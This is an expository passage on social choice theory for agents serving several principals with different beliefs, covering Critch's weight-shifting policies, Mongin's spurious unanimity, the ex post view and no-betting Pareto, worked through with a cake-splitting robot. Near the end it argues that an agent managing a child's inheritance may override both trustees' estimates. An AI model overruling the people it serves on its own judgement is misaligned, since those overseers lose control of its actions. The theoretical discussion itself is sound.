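Critch proves that a robot cannot carry out the colour bet if it looks at the cake, works out what each option is worth to Alice and Bob, and then maximizes a sum with fixed weights. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, nothing that matters to Alice or Bob is uncertain, so the options score the same as they did under Harsanyi's theorem, whatever the colour. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and both expect 20. If r is below one third, it always gives the whole cake to Bob and Alice expects 0, and the reverse holds if r is above two thirds. Both expect 27 from the colour bet, so every one of these policies is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

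Ties need separate treatment because the robot could use the colour to break them. If r is exactly one third, giving the cake to Bob and splitting it both score 20. The robot could then split a red cake and give Bob a green one. This is the fourth policy in the table, and it is Pareto-optimal. But giving Alice a whole red cake scores only 10, so the robot could never do that, and she expects at most 20. Likewise, Bob expects at most 20 if r is exactly two thirds.

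A robot that follows the recursion from equal starting weights carries out the bet. When it sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. When the cake is green, the scores for giving it to Alice and to Bob are swapped, so Bob gets it.

The weights can also shift without changing what the robot does. The robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person has more than two thirds of the total weight. If Alice thought red had a 60% chance and Bob thought green did, a red cake would raise Alice's share of the weight from 50% to 60%, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer the split, because each would value the bet at only 18. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.9 and both hold their original beliefs, a green cake makes their weights equal, so the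 robot splits a green cake but gives Alice all of a red one.

### Which disagreements shift the weights

A disagreement shifts the weights only if it makes the principals give different probabilities to something the agent observes. Suppose the robot's camera takes only black-and-white images. Alice and Bob still disagree about the colour, but they give the same probability to every possible image, so their weights stay equal and the robot splits the cake. Each expects 20 instead of 27. Before the robot is built, both would therefore prefer that it have a colour camera, even though neither cares about the colour. If they shared beliefs, they would gain nothing from the better camera.

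An unreliable camera shifts the weights less. If Alice and Bob agree that it shows the wrong colour one time in five, Alice's probability that the robot will see red is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and Bob's is 0.26. A bet on what the camera shows is then worth 22.2 to each of them, which is still better than an even split.

Disagreements that the agent never tests can still affect what it does. Suppose Alice thinks that an ingredient in the cake will make people ill in thirty years, long after the robot has finished its work, and Bob thinks that it is harmless. The robot uses Alice's opinion when it estimates what cake is worth to Alice, and Bob's when it estimates what cake is worth to Bob, but neither gains or loses weight. A principal can be badly wrong about the distant future without losing influence, even though a wrong guess about the colour of a cake would reduce it. The weights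 depend on how accurately each principal predicts the agent's observations, and this may be a poor guide to how accurate they are about what matters most.

### What the agent gives up

By the impossibility theorem, a weight-shifting agent for Alice and Bob cannot have both a single probability distribution and a single state-independent utility function. The agent in the coin problem has one probability distribution and one utility function over a larger set of states, each of which includes the result of the coin toss. Its utility function is not state-independent, because it depends on that result. A cake for Alice is worth 30 if the coin landed on her side and nothing if it landed on Bob's. Since the colour is evidence about the coin, the agent values a red cake for Alice at 27 and a green one at 3, as the adding robot did.

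Mongin analysed this way of avoiding the impossibility in 1998. Without state independence, each principal ranks acts by adding up a separate value for the consequence in each state. The agent can value the consequence in each state by taking a weighted sum of the principals' values for it. If the weights are positive, the resulting ranking satisfies every version of the Pareto principle and has the same form as the principals' rankings. Critch's recursion applies the same kind of sum to an agent that makes a series of decisions.

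Mongin was not impressed by the escape. He wrote that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox," because choices do not reveal beliefs once values can vary freely with the state. The cake robot's choices are consistent with a belief that red has a 50% chance, together with values of 27 for giving Alice a red cake or Bob a green one, and 3 for giving Alice a green cake or Bob a red one. They are equally consistent with Alice's belief that red has a 90% chance, if a cake for Alice is worth 15 whatever its colour and a cake for Bob is worth about 1.7 if it is red and 135 if it is green. Nothing the robot does can settle which description is right.

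Mongin therefore turned to a stricter theory, which Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983. It allows values to vary with the state but still identifies a person's probabilities, by asking what the person would choose if they held some other, given probabilities. Someone who values an umbrella more in the rain would do so however likely they thought rain was, so these hypothetical choices can separate tastes from beliefs. Mongin required the agent to respect unanimity in both hypothetical and actual choices, and much of the impossibility returned. If the principals' utilities are independent in every state in a group, strict Pareto requires them to agree about the relative probabilities of those states.

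The robot fails Mongin's test. Suppose Alice, Bob and the robot all gave red a 50% chance, and the robot had to choose between two plans. Under the first, Alice gets the cake only if it is red, and under the second, only if it is green. Otherwise the robot throws the cake away. Alice and Bob would be indifferent between the plans. If the robot really valued Alice's cake at 27 when red and 3 when green, it would prefer the first. But its preference for giving Alice red cakes comes entirely from her belief that the cake will be red, so the preference should disappear if she stopped believing this. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) likewise found that a Bayesian compromise between two Bayesians is possible only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities may depend on the state.

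How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. Mongin had in mind an observer who is a person like the others, such as the insurer consulting experts, and who could reasonably want opinions of their own. A machine that two parties own may not need any. Its behaviour is still orderly, because it solves a single decision problem and so never has a reason of its own to abandon its plan. But if the owners also want the machine to report how likely red is, they would have to build in a separate estimate, because they cannot infer the probability from its choices.

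### The argument from cooperation

The main argument for weight-shifting policies is that principals will agree to them. Each principal can usually refuse a joint project and do something else. If Alice could rent her own robot and expected 24 from it, she would reject a shared robot that always split the cake but accept one that carried out the colour bet. Critch explained to Filan why this favours Pareto-optimal policies in general. Negotiators seldom know exactly how good the other side's alternative is, so if a plan could be made better for one side without making it worse for the other, leaving it unimproved creates a needless risk that someone will refuse it.

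Critch and Russell apply this to products such as an office assistant that a whole team controls, or a security system that several companies or countries share. In their most serious case, two nations are deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may rush to build its own, with less time to make it safe. Critch says he did the work to help avert such a race. *New paper*, an announcement of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, argues that developers already have strong reasons to cooperate, because if aligning a superintelligent system is hard, whose values it serves matters far less than whether it is aligned at all. But developers disagree about how hard alignment is, so a policy that each of them prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing could make the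 incentive to cooperate more obvious.

The argument depends on what the principals expect before the agent starts work. Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals must remain willing to honour the contract after the agent has settled its implicit bets. Critch told Filan that he does not think agents ought to work this way, because the outcome can be unfair to people who were mistaken.

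The theorem leaves the principals to choose the starting weights, and sometimes these are not enough to determine the policy. Suppose Alice's alternative is worth 28 to her and Bob's is worth 20 to him. Neither the colour bet nor the policy that splits green cakes satisfies both of them, but an even mixture of the two does, since it gives Alice 28 and Bob 22.5. The robot can choose a mixture only if Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11. At that weight it is indifferent between the two policies and every mixture of them, so the recursion doesn't determine which mixture to use. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the achievable set is curved, which would remove such ties.

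Real people may also not insist on Pareto-optimality. A referee for the conference where Desai and colleagues presented their paper called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted its practical value (NIPS, 2018). In the referee's experience, people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side, and they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. The first doubt matters less while Alice and Bob are bargaining, because the colour bet treats them alike and each prefers it to an even split, but it matters more once the robot has seen the cake and one of them gets nothing. The second doubt applies to any method that needs numerical probabilities from its principals.

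Few researchers have built on the theorem. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individuals in several groups had shown interest but that no "flurry of follow up work" had resulted, and there is little sign of one in 2025 or 2026. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (August 2026) surveys several ways of serving parties who conflict, including welfare functions, bargaining and games between the parties, but it defines the conflict as one between their values. Economists still work on principals with different beliefs, but recent papers such as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) study principals who hold sets of priors, without developing policies that shift weight as evidence comes in.

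## Using one set of probabilities: spurious unanimity and the ex post view

A weight-shifting agent carries out the colour bet because Alice and Bob both want it to. Mongin argued that an agreement like theirs gives the agent no reason to act. He called the problem *spurious unanimity*, in which people prefer the same act only because they disagree about both the facts and the values, and the two disagreements cancel out. He presented the argument at a conference in 1997, but it wasn't published in a journal until almost two decades later.

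If Mongin is right, an agent may disregard some unanimous preferences, and so may judge every act by a single set of probabilities.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

Mongin argues that the agent should have a reason for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason, however many people share it. Everyone in a country might prefer one route for a new motorway without having considered what it would do to the environment. The agent therefore has to know why they prefer it. But an agent that follows the Pareto principle is supposed to add nothing of its own, so it can draw its reasons only from the principals' preferences and their reasons for them. It can adopt the principals' reasons if those reasons agree, but if they conflict it would have to favour one side, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose. The agent may still share the unanimous preference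 in that case, but it is not obliged to.

In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming is considering a bridge across the river on its border. The neighbouring country has modernized quickly, with some harm to its own traditions and environment. One group of citizens welcomes the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods, people and techniques that will sweep away what they regard as a backward way of life. The other group loves the old ways. They think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. An international organization will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. They all agree, but at least one group will be disappointed whatever the bridge does. Mongin concludes that the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build.

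Mongin assumes that all these people are rational and can explain their preferences, so he is not just objecting to foolish wishes. The problem is how their reasons fit together, which a little algebra makes clear. Let act *a* produce outcome c if event E happens and outcome c′ if it doesn't, and let act *b* do the reverse. The difference between the two acts, for a person with probabilities p and utilities u, is

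value of *a* − value of *b* = [p(E) − p(not E)] × [u(c) − u(c′)]

Both brackets are positive for someone who thinks E is likely and prefers c, and both are negative for someone who thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′. The product is positive in either case, so both people prefer *a*. If *a* is the colour bet and *b* is its mirror image, in which Bob gets a red cake and Alice a green one, the difference is 0.8 × 30 = 24 for Alice and (−0.8) × (−30) = 24 for Bob.

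Spurious unanimity is common in Savage's framework, because even two people with nearly the same beliefs will disagree about whether some events are more likely than not. If they also rank two outcomes in opposite orders, we can assign one outcome to any of these events and the other to its complement so that both people prefer the resulting act to the one with the outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that there are infinitely many such cases. Mongin and Pivato add that every proof of the impossibility theorem must rely on spurious unanimity at some step.

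Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, give a more familiar example, in which people must choose a voting rule before they vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them. When someone proposes a two-thirds rule, both camps back it because each expects to win, but they cannot both be right. If voters are evenly split, the amendment fails under the rule its supporters backed.

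### The same argument without uncertainty

Mongin thought his argument also applied when everyone knows what will happen. Suppose it is certain that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The people he calls cynics are glad to lose the traditions but dislike the convenience, because they fear that better-off poor people will demand more political power. The people he calls sentimentalists are glad of the convenience but regret losing the traditions. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both want the bridge. Mongin thought the agent would still have no reason to go along with them, because it would first have to decide whose reasons were right.

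This extension is less convincing. Suppose the cynics value the end of the traditions at 3 and the convenience at −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and 3. Each group gains 2 on balance. A weighted sum of the gains favours the bridge for any positive weights, so the agent does not have to decide whose reasons are better. New information won't end the agreement either, since neither group has made a mistake. Many political compromises work like this. A budget may pass because one party wants the tax cut and tolerates the school spending, while the other wants the spending and tolerates the tax cut. If opposed reasons made an agreement worthless, an agent would have no reason to respect such deals.

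The colour bet is different because Alice's and Bob's estimates of the odds cannot both be accurate. This conflict between their beliefs makes their agreement suspect, whereas a conflict between values alone would not.

### Separating facts from values

The economist Peter Hammond and others had already separated beliefs from values. On their *ex post view*, the agent combines the principals' utilities for final outcomes into its own utility function. It then forms its own probabilities and ranks acts by subjective expected utility. The agent must satisfy only the ex post Pareto principle, so it may reject an uncertain act that all the principals want.

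Mongin and Pivato describe the usual justification for the ex post view, which is that people have authority over their own values but not over the facts. Nobody can tell Alice she is wrong to prefer a whole cake to half of one, but she can be wrong about the colour, and an agent with better evidence has no reason to accept her estimate. Hammond also argued that an observer's choices should be consistent over time, and he connected this with the axioms of expected utility. This is weaker support for the ex post view, because a weight-shifting agent also sticks to its plan.

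The philosopher John Broome goes further and rejects the Pareto principle altogether. *Weighing goods* (Broome 1991) calls it an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what people prefer with what is good overall. Broome thinks we should connect people's preferences with what ought to happen, as democracy does, or connect what is good for each person with what is good overall. If the robot considers what is good for Alice and Bob, it has to estimate how likely the bet is to give each of them cake, and it has no obvious reason to use one estimate of the colour for her good and another for his. With a single estimate, the bet cannot be better than the split for both of them, so the robot can split the cake without passing up an option that is better for everyone. Mongin did not go as far as Broome, and thought that a principle about preferences might still be defensible if it also took account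 of people's reasons.

An ex post robot that weights Alice and Bob equally does not need to estimate the chance of red. Whatever the colour, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while the split gives them a total of 40. The robot therefore ranks the split higher, although both principals prefer the bet.

The robot's reasoning relies on *statewise dominance*, the principle that one act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. This is a much weaker requirement than subjective expected utility, and many theories that reject expected utility retain it. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if statewise dominance replaces the *sure-thing principle*, which most decision theorists consider Savage's crucial axiom. An agent that rejects expected utility but keeps statewise dominance will therefore still come into conflict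 with its principals.

In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) treat the problem as a direct conflict between statewise dominance and the Pareto principle. They use two examples from earlier work. In one, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and is 85% sure that he will win. In the other, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or eight years for whichever child does better in a test. Each child values each year at 1 and thinks they have a one-third chance of coming first. The table compares these examples with the cake and with a gamble from Mongin and Pivato, in which one person gains 20 and the other loses 10, and each is 60% sure of winning.

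| Options | Each principal expects | Total in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Colour bet or even split | 27 or 20 | 30 or 40 |
| Duel or no duel | 0.1 or 0 | −4 or 0 |
| Eight years for one child or three for each | 2.67 or 3 | 8 or 6 |
| Mongin and Pivato's gamble or no gamble | 8 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

In the first three cases, an agent that adds up the utilities in each state rejects what both principals want, but in the last it agrees with them. Mongin and Pivato present their gamble as a typical case of spurious unanimity, but the winner gains more than the loser loses, so an ex post agent with equal weights would take it too. Ceron and Vergopoulos point out that the Pareto principle and statewise dominance can conflict only when unanimity is spurious, but that spurious unanimity does not always produce a conflict.

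Most people would probably want the agent to stop the duel. The education case seems to favour the Pareto principle, since it is hard to see why the father should leave one child with nothing when both would rather share. But the problem may come from simply adding up the years. The ex post Pareto principle allows the agent to care about equality as well. The agent could, for example, take the square root of each child's years before adding. Three years each would then score about 3.5, and eight years for one child would score about 2.8, whichever child did better in the test. The agent would choose the equal division, as the children do, and would still satisfy statewise dominance.

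Ceron and Vergopoulos prefer to weaken both principles. They require the agent to favour an act only if all the principals favour it and its outcome is also at least as good in every state. Together with some standard axioms, this leads to a compromise:

value of an act = γ × (weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the agent's own expected utility)

Each principal's expected utility uses that principal's own probabilities, and the agent's expected utility uses the agent's. γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the agent behaves like the adding robot, and if it is 0, the agent relies entirely on its own judgement. In between, the agent acts as if it were one more principal, whose utility function is the weighted sum of the other principals'.

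With equal weights, this agent forbids the duel if γ is below 20/21, pays for both children if γ is above 3/4, and makes the colour bet if γ is above 5/12. An agent with a γ of 0.9 therefore does all three. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest that γ can represent how paternalistic the agent is. But if the principals' utilities are independent and those who count have different beliefs, only a γ of 1 guarantees that the agent follows every unanimous preference, and only a γ of 0 guarantees statewise dominance.

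### Where the agent's probabilities come from

The robot's comparison of the bet with the split didn't depend on the chance of red, but this was unusual. Suppose it must choose between two other plans. Under Alice's plan, she gets the cake if it is red, and under Bob's plan, he gets it if it is green. Under either plan, the robot throws the cake away if it is the other colour. If the robot uses Alice's beliefs, her plan scores 27 and Bob's scores 3. If it uses Bob's beliefs, the scores are reversed. The choice of probabilities can therefore favour one principal as much as the choice of weights can.

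Mongin complains that Hammond and like-minded economists never settled how the agent should form its probabilities. At most they recommended using all the relevant information, which he considered reasonable but rather vague. In their defence, every decision-maker has this problem. Savage's axioms do not determine Alice's probability that the cake is red either, so she has to look for evidence. An ex post agent can do the same, and can count the principals' opinions as evidence. Mongin uses an example about balls in an urn to show that their opinions together sometimes reveal more than any one of them knows. Even their agreement about a probability can be misleading if they have different private information, as *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out.

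This defence works best when the principals trust the same evidence. If Alice trusts one laboratory and Bob another, a robot that relies on either laboratory favours the principal who trusts it. Alice and Bob will have to bargain over the robot's sources of information as well as its weights, and neither has any reason to concede that the other's laboratory is better.

### When outcomes are themselves uncertain

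Another objection is that the outcomes may not be "final". An ex post agent ignores the principals' probabilities when it judges acts but relies on their preferences between outcomes. Yet an outcome such as "the bridge is open" could lead to many different futures. How much someone values it depends partly on what they expect to happen next, so their beliefs still influence the agent. Mongin, who found the objection powerful, credits it to Broome and to Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse.

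Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, illustrates the problem using the example of company directors who are deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. A simple model of the decision has two outcomes, a factory or no factory. A more detailed one also includes whether the euro rises or falls against the dollar. A director's utility for the factory in the simple model becomes a mixture of utilities and beliefs about the exchange rate in the detailed one. Adding this detail should not change any director's preferences, because the directors had already considered the exchange rate when deciding how much they wanted the factory.

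It can still change what an ex post agent does. Suppose two directors each expect 27 with the factory and 20 without it. In the simple model, the factory scores 54 and the alternative scores 40, so the agent builds the factory.

Now suppose the factory's value depends on the exchange rate. One director is 90% sure that the euro will rise, and values the factory at 30 if it does and at 0 if it doesn't. The other is 90% sure that the euro will fall, and values the factory at 30 if it does and at 0 if it doesn't. Each still expects 27, but their values now add up to 30 whatever the euro does, so the agent doesn't build the factory.

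A further detail can reverse the decision again. Suppose that, if the company does not build, a rival may enter the market. The first director is 90% sure that it will, and values not building at 22.2 in that case and at 0 otherwise. The second director again has the opposite beliefs and values. Each still expects 20 from not building, but the total is now only 22.2 whatever the rival does. The factory's total is still 30, so the agent builds, even though neither director has changed their mind.

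Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, call such reversals "flipping". According to Hild's *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, every Pareto-optimal ex post rule is unstable in this way. If the group's choice between two options also does not depend on which others are available, the reversals can continue forever. Hild found the same weakness in the philosopher Isaac Levi's method, which considers how each person would value an act under every person's probabilities. By contrast, an agent that adds the directors' expected utilities scores the factory at 54 and the alternative at 40 in all three models.

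Each reversal requires a new disagreement. If the directors had agreed on the chance that the rival would enter, and the agent had used the same figure, the extra detail would have left the expected total for not building at 40. An ex post agent can therefore stop adding detail once the principals agree about everything its model leaves out. This fits what Hammond and others seem to have had in mind, since Mongin observes that they were more concerned with whether people's probabilities differed than with whether the uncertainty was over.

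But people may never run out of things to disagree about, and an agent with limited time can consider only some of them, so its decision may depend on which ones it happens to consider. The two directors both want the factory, so they would have a reason to keep exchange rates out of the discussion. Mongin and Pivato conclude that if the ex ante principle is accepted despite its faults, it will be because there is no real ex post alternative.

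### Overruling people about their own affairs

The cake belongs to Alice and Bob, and each thinks the robot's refusal to bet leaves them worse off by 7. If the robot splits the cake anyway, it appears to be protecting them from their own decision. Ceron and Vergopoulos argue that respecting people as rational beings includes respecting their ability to assess reasons and live by their assessments. They add that a ban on speculation can prevent people from learning.

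One reply is that the robot forbids nothing when it splits the cake. Alice and Bob can still bet their halves on the colour, with the same result as if the robot had made the bet. Declining to arrange a bet is milder paternalism than preventing one. But the reply fails when the principals cannot make the bet themselves, as when two countries depend on a shared machine.

The charge of paternalism is most serious when only one person has anything at stake. Suppose the robot again chooses between giving Alice the cake if it is red and letting a random draw decide whether she gets it, but the draw now gives her a 60% chance. Alice expects 27 from the first plan and 18 from the draw. Bob gets nothing either way. If the robot gives red a 50% chance, it values the first plan at 15 and the draw at 18, so it chooses the draw. Spurious unanimity is a weak justification for this decision, because Bob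 has no opposing interest and nobody is betting against Alice. The robot has replaced her opinion with its own in a matter that affects only her.

Whether an agent may do this could depend on whose interests are at stake. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines two people considering an investment. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One person gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each puts the chance of success at 9% and wants to decline. But if we average their probabilities for each event, each event has a 50% chance and the investment has a 25% chance of success, which makes it a good bet.

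Nehring thinks the case for respecting the two people's wishes is strong if they are investing their own money. He assumes that each already knows the other's opinion and the group's estimate, and still disagrees with both. Acting on the 25% figure would amount to telling them that they ought to believe something else. He objects that reasonable people can disagree, so a disagreement does not show that either of them has made an error. He also argues that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

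Now suppose they are trustees, investing for a child who will inherit the money. They have no right to make mistakes with the child's inheritance, so their own preferences no longer matter in themselves, and their opinions are useful only as information about the investment. Nehring argues that the trustees may therefore be right to act on the group's estimate and invest, although neither would do so alone. He admits that this is somewhat paradoxical, since a single trustee with the same evidence would be right to decline.

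Courts face a similar problem. Suppose damages are due only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these claims, so all three would deny damages. Yet two of the three judges accept each claim, so a court that votes on the claims separately will award damages. Nehring regards judges as a clear example of people with a shared responsibility. Their agreement about the result carries less weight than it would if they were deciding something for themselves.

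On this distinction, the robot should make the colour bet, because Alice and Bob are dividing their own cake. The bridge is a harder case because the consequences will also affect the citizens' children, who have had no say. An agent responsible for the next generation has reason to estimate what the bridge will actually do, even if every living citizen wants it.

### When the agent is the better forecaster

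Suppose the agent is a robot whose forecasts are usually better than its principals'. On the ex post view, it should act on its own forecasts and treat the principals' opinions only as evidence. Doing so can serve their values. Alice, for example, wants cake, and cares about the colour only because the plan depends on it. If the robot has good grounds for giving red a 50% chance, the random draw is more likely to get her cake.

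The robot can also tell Alice what it knows before it acts. If she trusts its record, she will adopt its estimate and choose the draw herself, so the robot will have nothing to overrule. The conflict remains only if she hears the forecast and rejects it. They then disagree about how reliable the robot is, and its past success may not settle the matter, because a good record on questions resolved within weeks is weaker evidence about a bridge's effects on a country over thirty years.

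Sharing a forecast can also end an agreement. If the robot announces that the cake is red, Bob will no longer want the colour bet. He and Alice can both look forward to the bet only if they commit to it before they hear the colour. A machine that immediately tells its principals what it learns would therefore prevent some spurious agreements without overriding anyone.

An ex post agent is easier to check than a weight-shifting one, because it has a single set of probabilities that its principals can compare with events. But they can judge its accuracy only over many forecasts. In any single case, an agent that overrules them because its probabilities are more accurate looks the same as one that is overconfident or is pursuing another aim. This is a reason for the agent to advise them and then do as they ask when the decision concerns only their own affairs. An agent that manages a child's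 inheritance has less reason to defer to the trustees. If it has good evidence that an investment has a 25% chance of paying back ten times its cost, it should not decline just because both trustees put the chance at 9%.

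## Respecting only some unanimous preferences

The ex post view releases an agent from every unanimous preference about uncertain acts, including those that do not depend on any disagreement. If Alice and Bob agree on the odds of a raffle and both want the robot to enter it for them, a robot bound only by the ex post principle can still refuse because it has its own view of the odds. Mongin's argument does not seem to justify going this far. Since 2004, economists have proposed several narrower principles that require the agent to respect unanimous preferences unless they are spurious.

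### Agreement about the odds

The duel in the previous section comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). With utilities of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing, a gentleman should fight only if his chance of winning is more than five-sixths. Both are willing to fight because each puts his own chance at 85% or more. If they agreed about who was likely to win, at least one of them would refuse to fight.

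Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it. A draft of their paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), makes a similar point about a choice that affects one person. Mary prefers coffee to tea and chooses the cup she thinks contains coffee. Everyone else is convinced that she has mixed up the cups. Nobody else cares what she drinks, so strict Pareto would require society to prefer the cup she chose.

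Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to acts with agreed odds, meaning acts whose outcomes depend only on events to which all the principals give the same probability. If every principal is indifferent between two such acts, the agent must be too. They prove that an agent with one probability distribution and one utility function satisfies this condition if and only if

p₀ = b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ, where the b's add up to 1

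u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

This is separate aggregation of utilities and beliefs. The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, since acts whose outcomes have agreed probabilities work like his lotteries. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition concerns only events whose probabilities the principals agree on, but it determines how the agent must treat events whose probabilities they dispute.

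The proof begins with an event to which every principal gives a probability of 50%. They are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the agent must also give it 50%. Suppose the cake has a candle. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake is red and a 10% chance that the candle is blue, while Bob gives 10% to the red cake and 90% to the blue candle. If the states are finely divisible, there is an event to which everyone, including the agent, gives a probability halfway between their probabilities for a red cake and a blue candle. For Alice and Bob this is 50%, so it must be 50% for the agent too. The agent's probabilities for a red cake and a blue candle must therefore add up to 100%. Together, many constraints of this kind leave only the weighted averages of the principals' probabilities.

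The theorem allows some of the a's and b's to be zero or negative, so it does not guarantee that everyone counts. For example, an agent that copied Alice in everything would satisfy the condition. Excluding such agents requires stronger versions of the condition, like those that make Harsanyi's weights positive.

The restricted condition does not apply to the colour bet, because Alice and Bob disagree about the colour. But an agent that the theorem describes will still turn the bet down. If it weights Alice and Bob equally, it prefers splitting the cake whatever probability it gives to red, as an ex post robot does. If the weights are unequal, either splitting the cake or always giving it to the same person scores higher than the bet.

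The condition also does not protect Alice's preferences in her own affairs. A robot that averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs assigns red a 50% chance, so it would still choose the draw with a 60% chance of cake when Alice would rather rely on the colour. Bob's belief overrides her preference even though he has nothing at stake.

### A belief that everyone could share

People in business often make deals without agreeing on the odds. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist, Agnes, with an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million.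 The deal does not depend on their disagreement, because it would suit both of them if they shared any estimate above one in six.

The *no-betting Pareto* criterion approves deals like this one. A principal is *involved* in a choice between acts f and g if the two acts differ in value to that principal in at least one state. Act f dominates act g if

- every involved principal prefers f to g by their own beliefs, and
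- there is at least one probability distribution that would make them all prefer f to g if they all held it.

The shared belief can be one that nobody actually holds. The colour bet fails the test because a shared belief would have to give red a probability both above two thirds and below one third. The duel fails too, because the belief would have to give each man more than a five-sixths chance of winning. But Mongin and Pivato's gamble, in which the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 10, passes because each person would expect to gain 5 if both thought they had an even chance.

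Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief under which everyone gains from f exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the involved principals, f gives a higher weighted total of utility than g in at least one state. This condition is necessary because, if everyone gains from f on average under some shared belief, any weighted total of their gains is also positive on average, so it must be positive in some state. The colour bet fails because, with equal weights, it gives a lower total than the split whether the cake is red or green. The criterion therefore withholds approval whenever, under some weighting of the principals, an ex post agent would have no reason in any state to prefer the option they want.

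The no-betting criterion supports Alice in her own affairs. She is the only person involved in the choice between the draw and the cake if it is red, so her own belief serves as the shared one. But as the proof for the cake showed, no robot with a single set of beliefs can always defer to Alice in her affairs and to Bob in his.

No-betting Pareto therefore does not avoid the impossibility theorem for an agent that must rank every pair of acts. Gilboa and colleagues use it more narrowly, to decide whether a particular exchange deserves approval. One practical advantage is that a regulator can apply it without knowing what the parties believe. If they are willing to trade, the regulator needs to know only their utility functions and what each owns before and after the trade.

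The shared belief can be one that all the principals reject, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose someone adds a third state, in which a baker makes sure that Alice and Bob each get a whole cake if they take the colour bet. Both consider this state impossible, so it doesn't affect their preferences. But both would want the bet if they were certain of this state, so the bet now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that the test requires choosing the states carefully. They still allow such beliefs because when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and perhaps all of them are.

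### Every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, take a stricter approach. In their example, the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson bet $100 on whether a pillow's filling was natural or artificial. Joe was 90% sure that it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure that it was artificial. They would have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would have to pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

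The *belief-neutral* criterion treats every weighted average of the principals' beliefs as reasonable. In the cake example, these beliefs give red a probability between 10% and 90%. One version of the criterion compares total welfare, using fixed weights for the principals. One act is superior to another if its expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights, the split is superior to the colour bet, because under every reasonable belief its expected total is 40 and the bet's is 30.

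The other version does not need fixed weights. An act is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative is better for at least one principal and worse for none. The alternative can depend on the belief. Under Alice's belief, the colour bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A draw that gives Alice the whole cake with 80% probability and otherwise splits it is worth 28 to her and 4 to him. Similar draws beat the bet under every other reasonable belief, so the bet is inefficient. The split is efficient because, under any shared belief, any alternative that is better for Alice is worse for Bob.

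Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, so the no-betting criterion cannot rank the split above it and can only leave the two unranked. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues can rank the split higher because it does not use what each person prefers under their own beliefs. They justify this by assuming that the planner knows that some of these beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not which ones. The table compares three approaches. The averaging agent and the belief-neutral criterion weight the principals equally.

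| Choice | Agent that averages beliefs | No-betting Pareto | Belief-neutral welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bet or even split | Split | No ranking | Split |
| Duel or no duel | No duel | No ranking | No duel |
| Mongin and Pivato's gamble or no gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Cake for Alice if red, or a 60% chance of it | 60% chance | Cake if red | No ranking |

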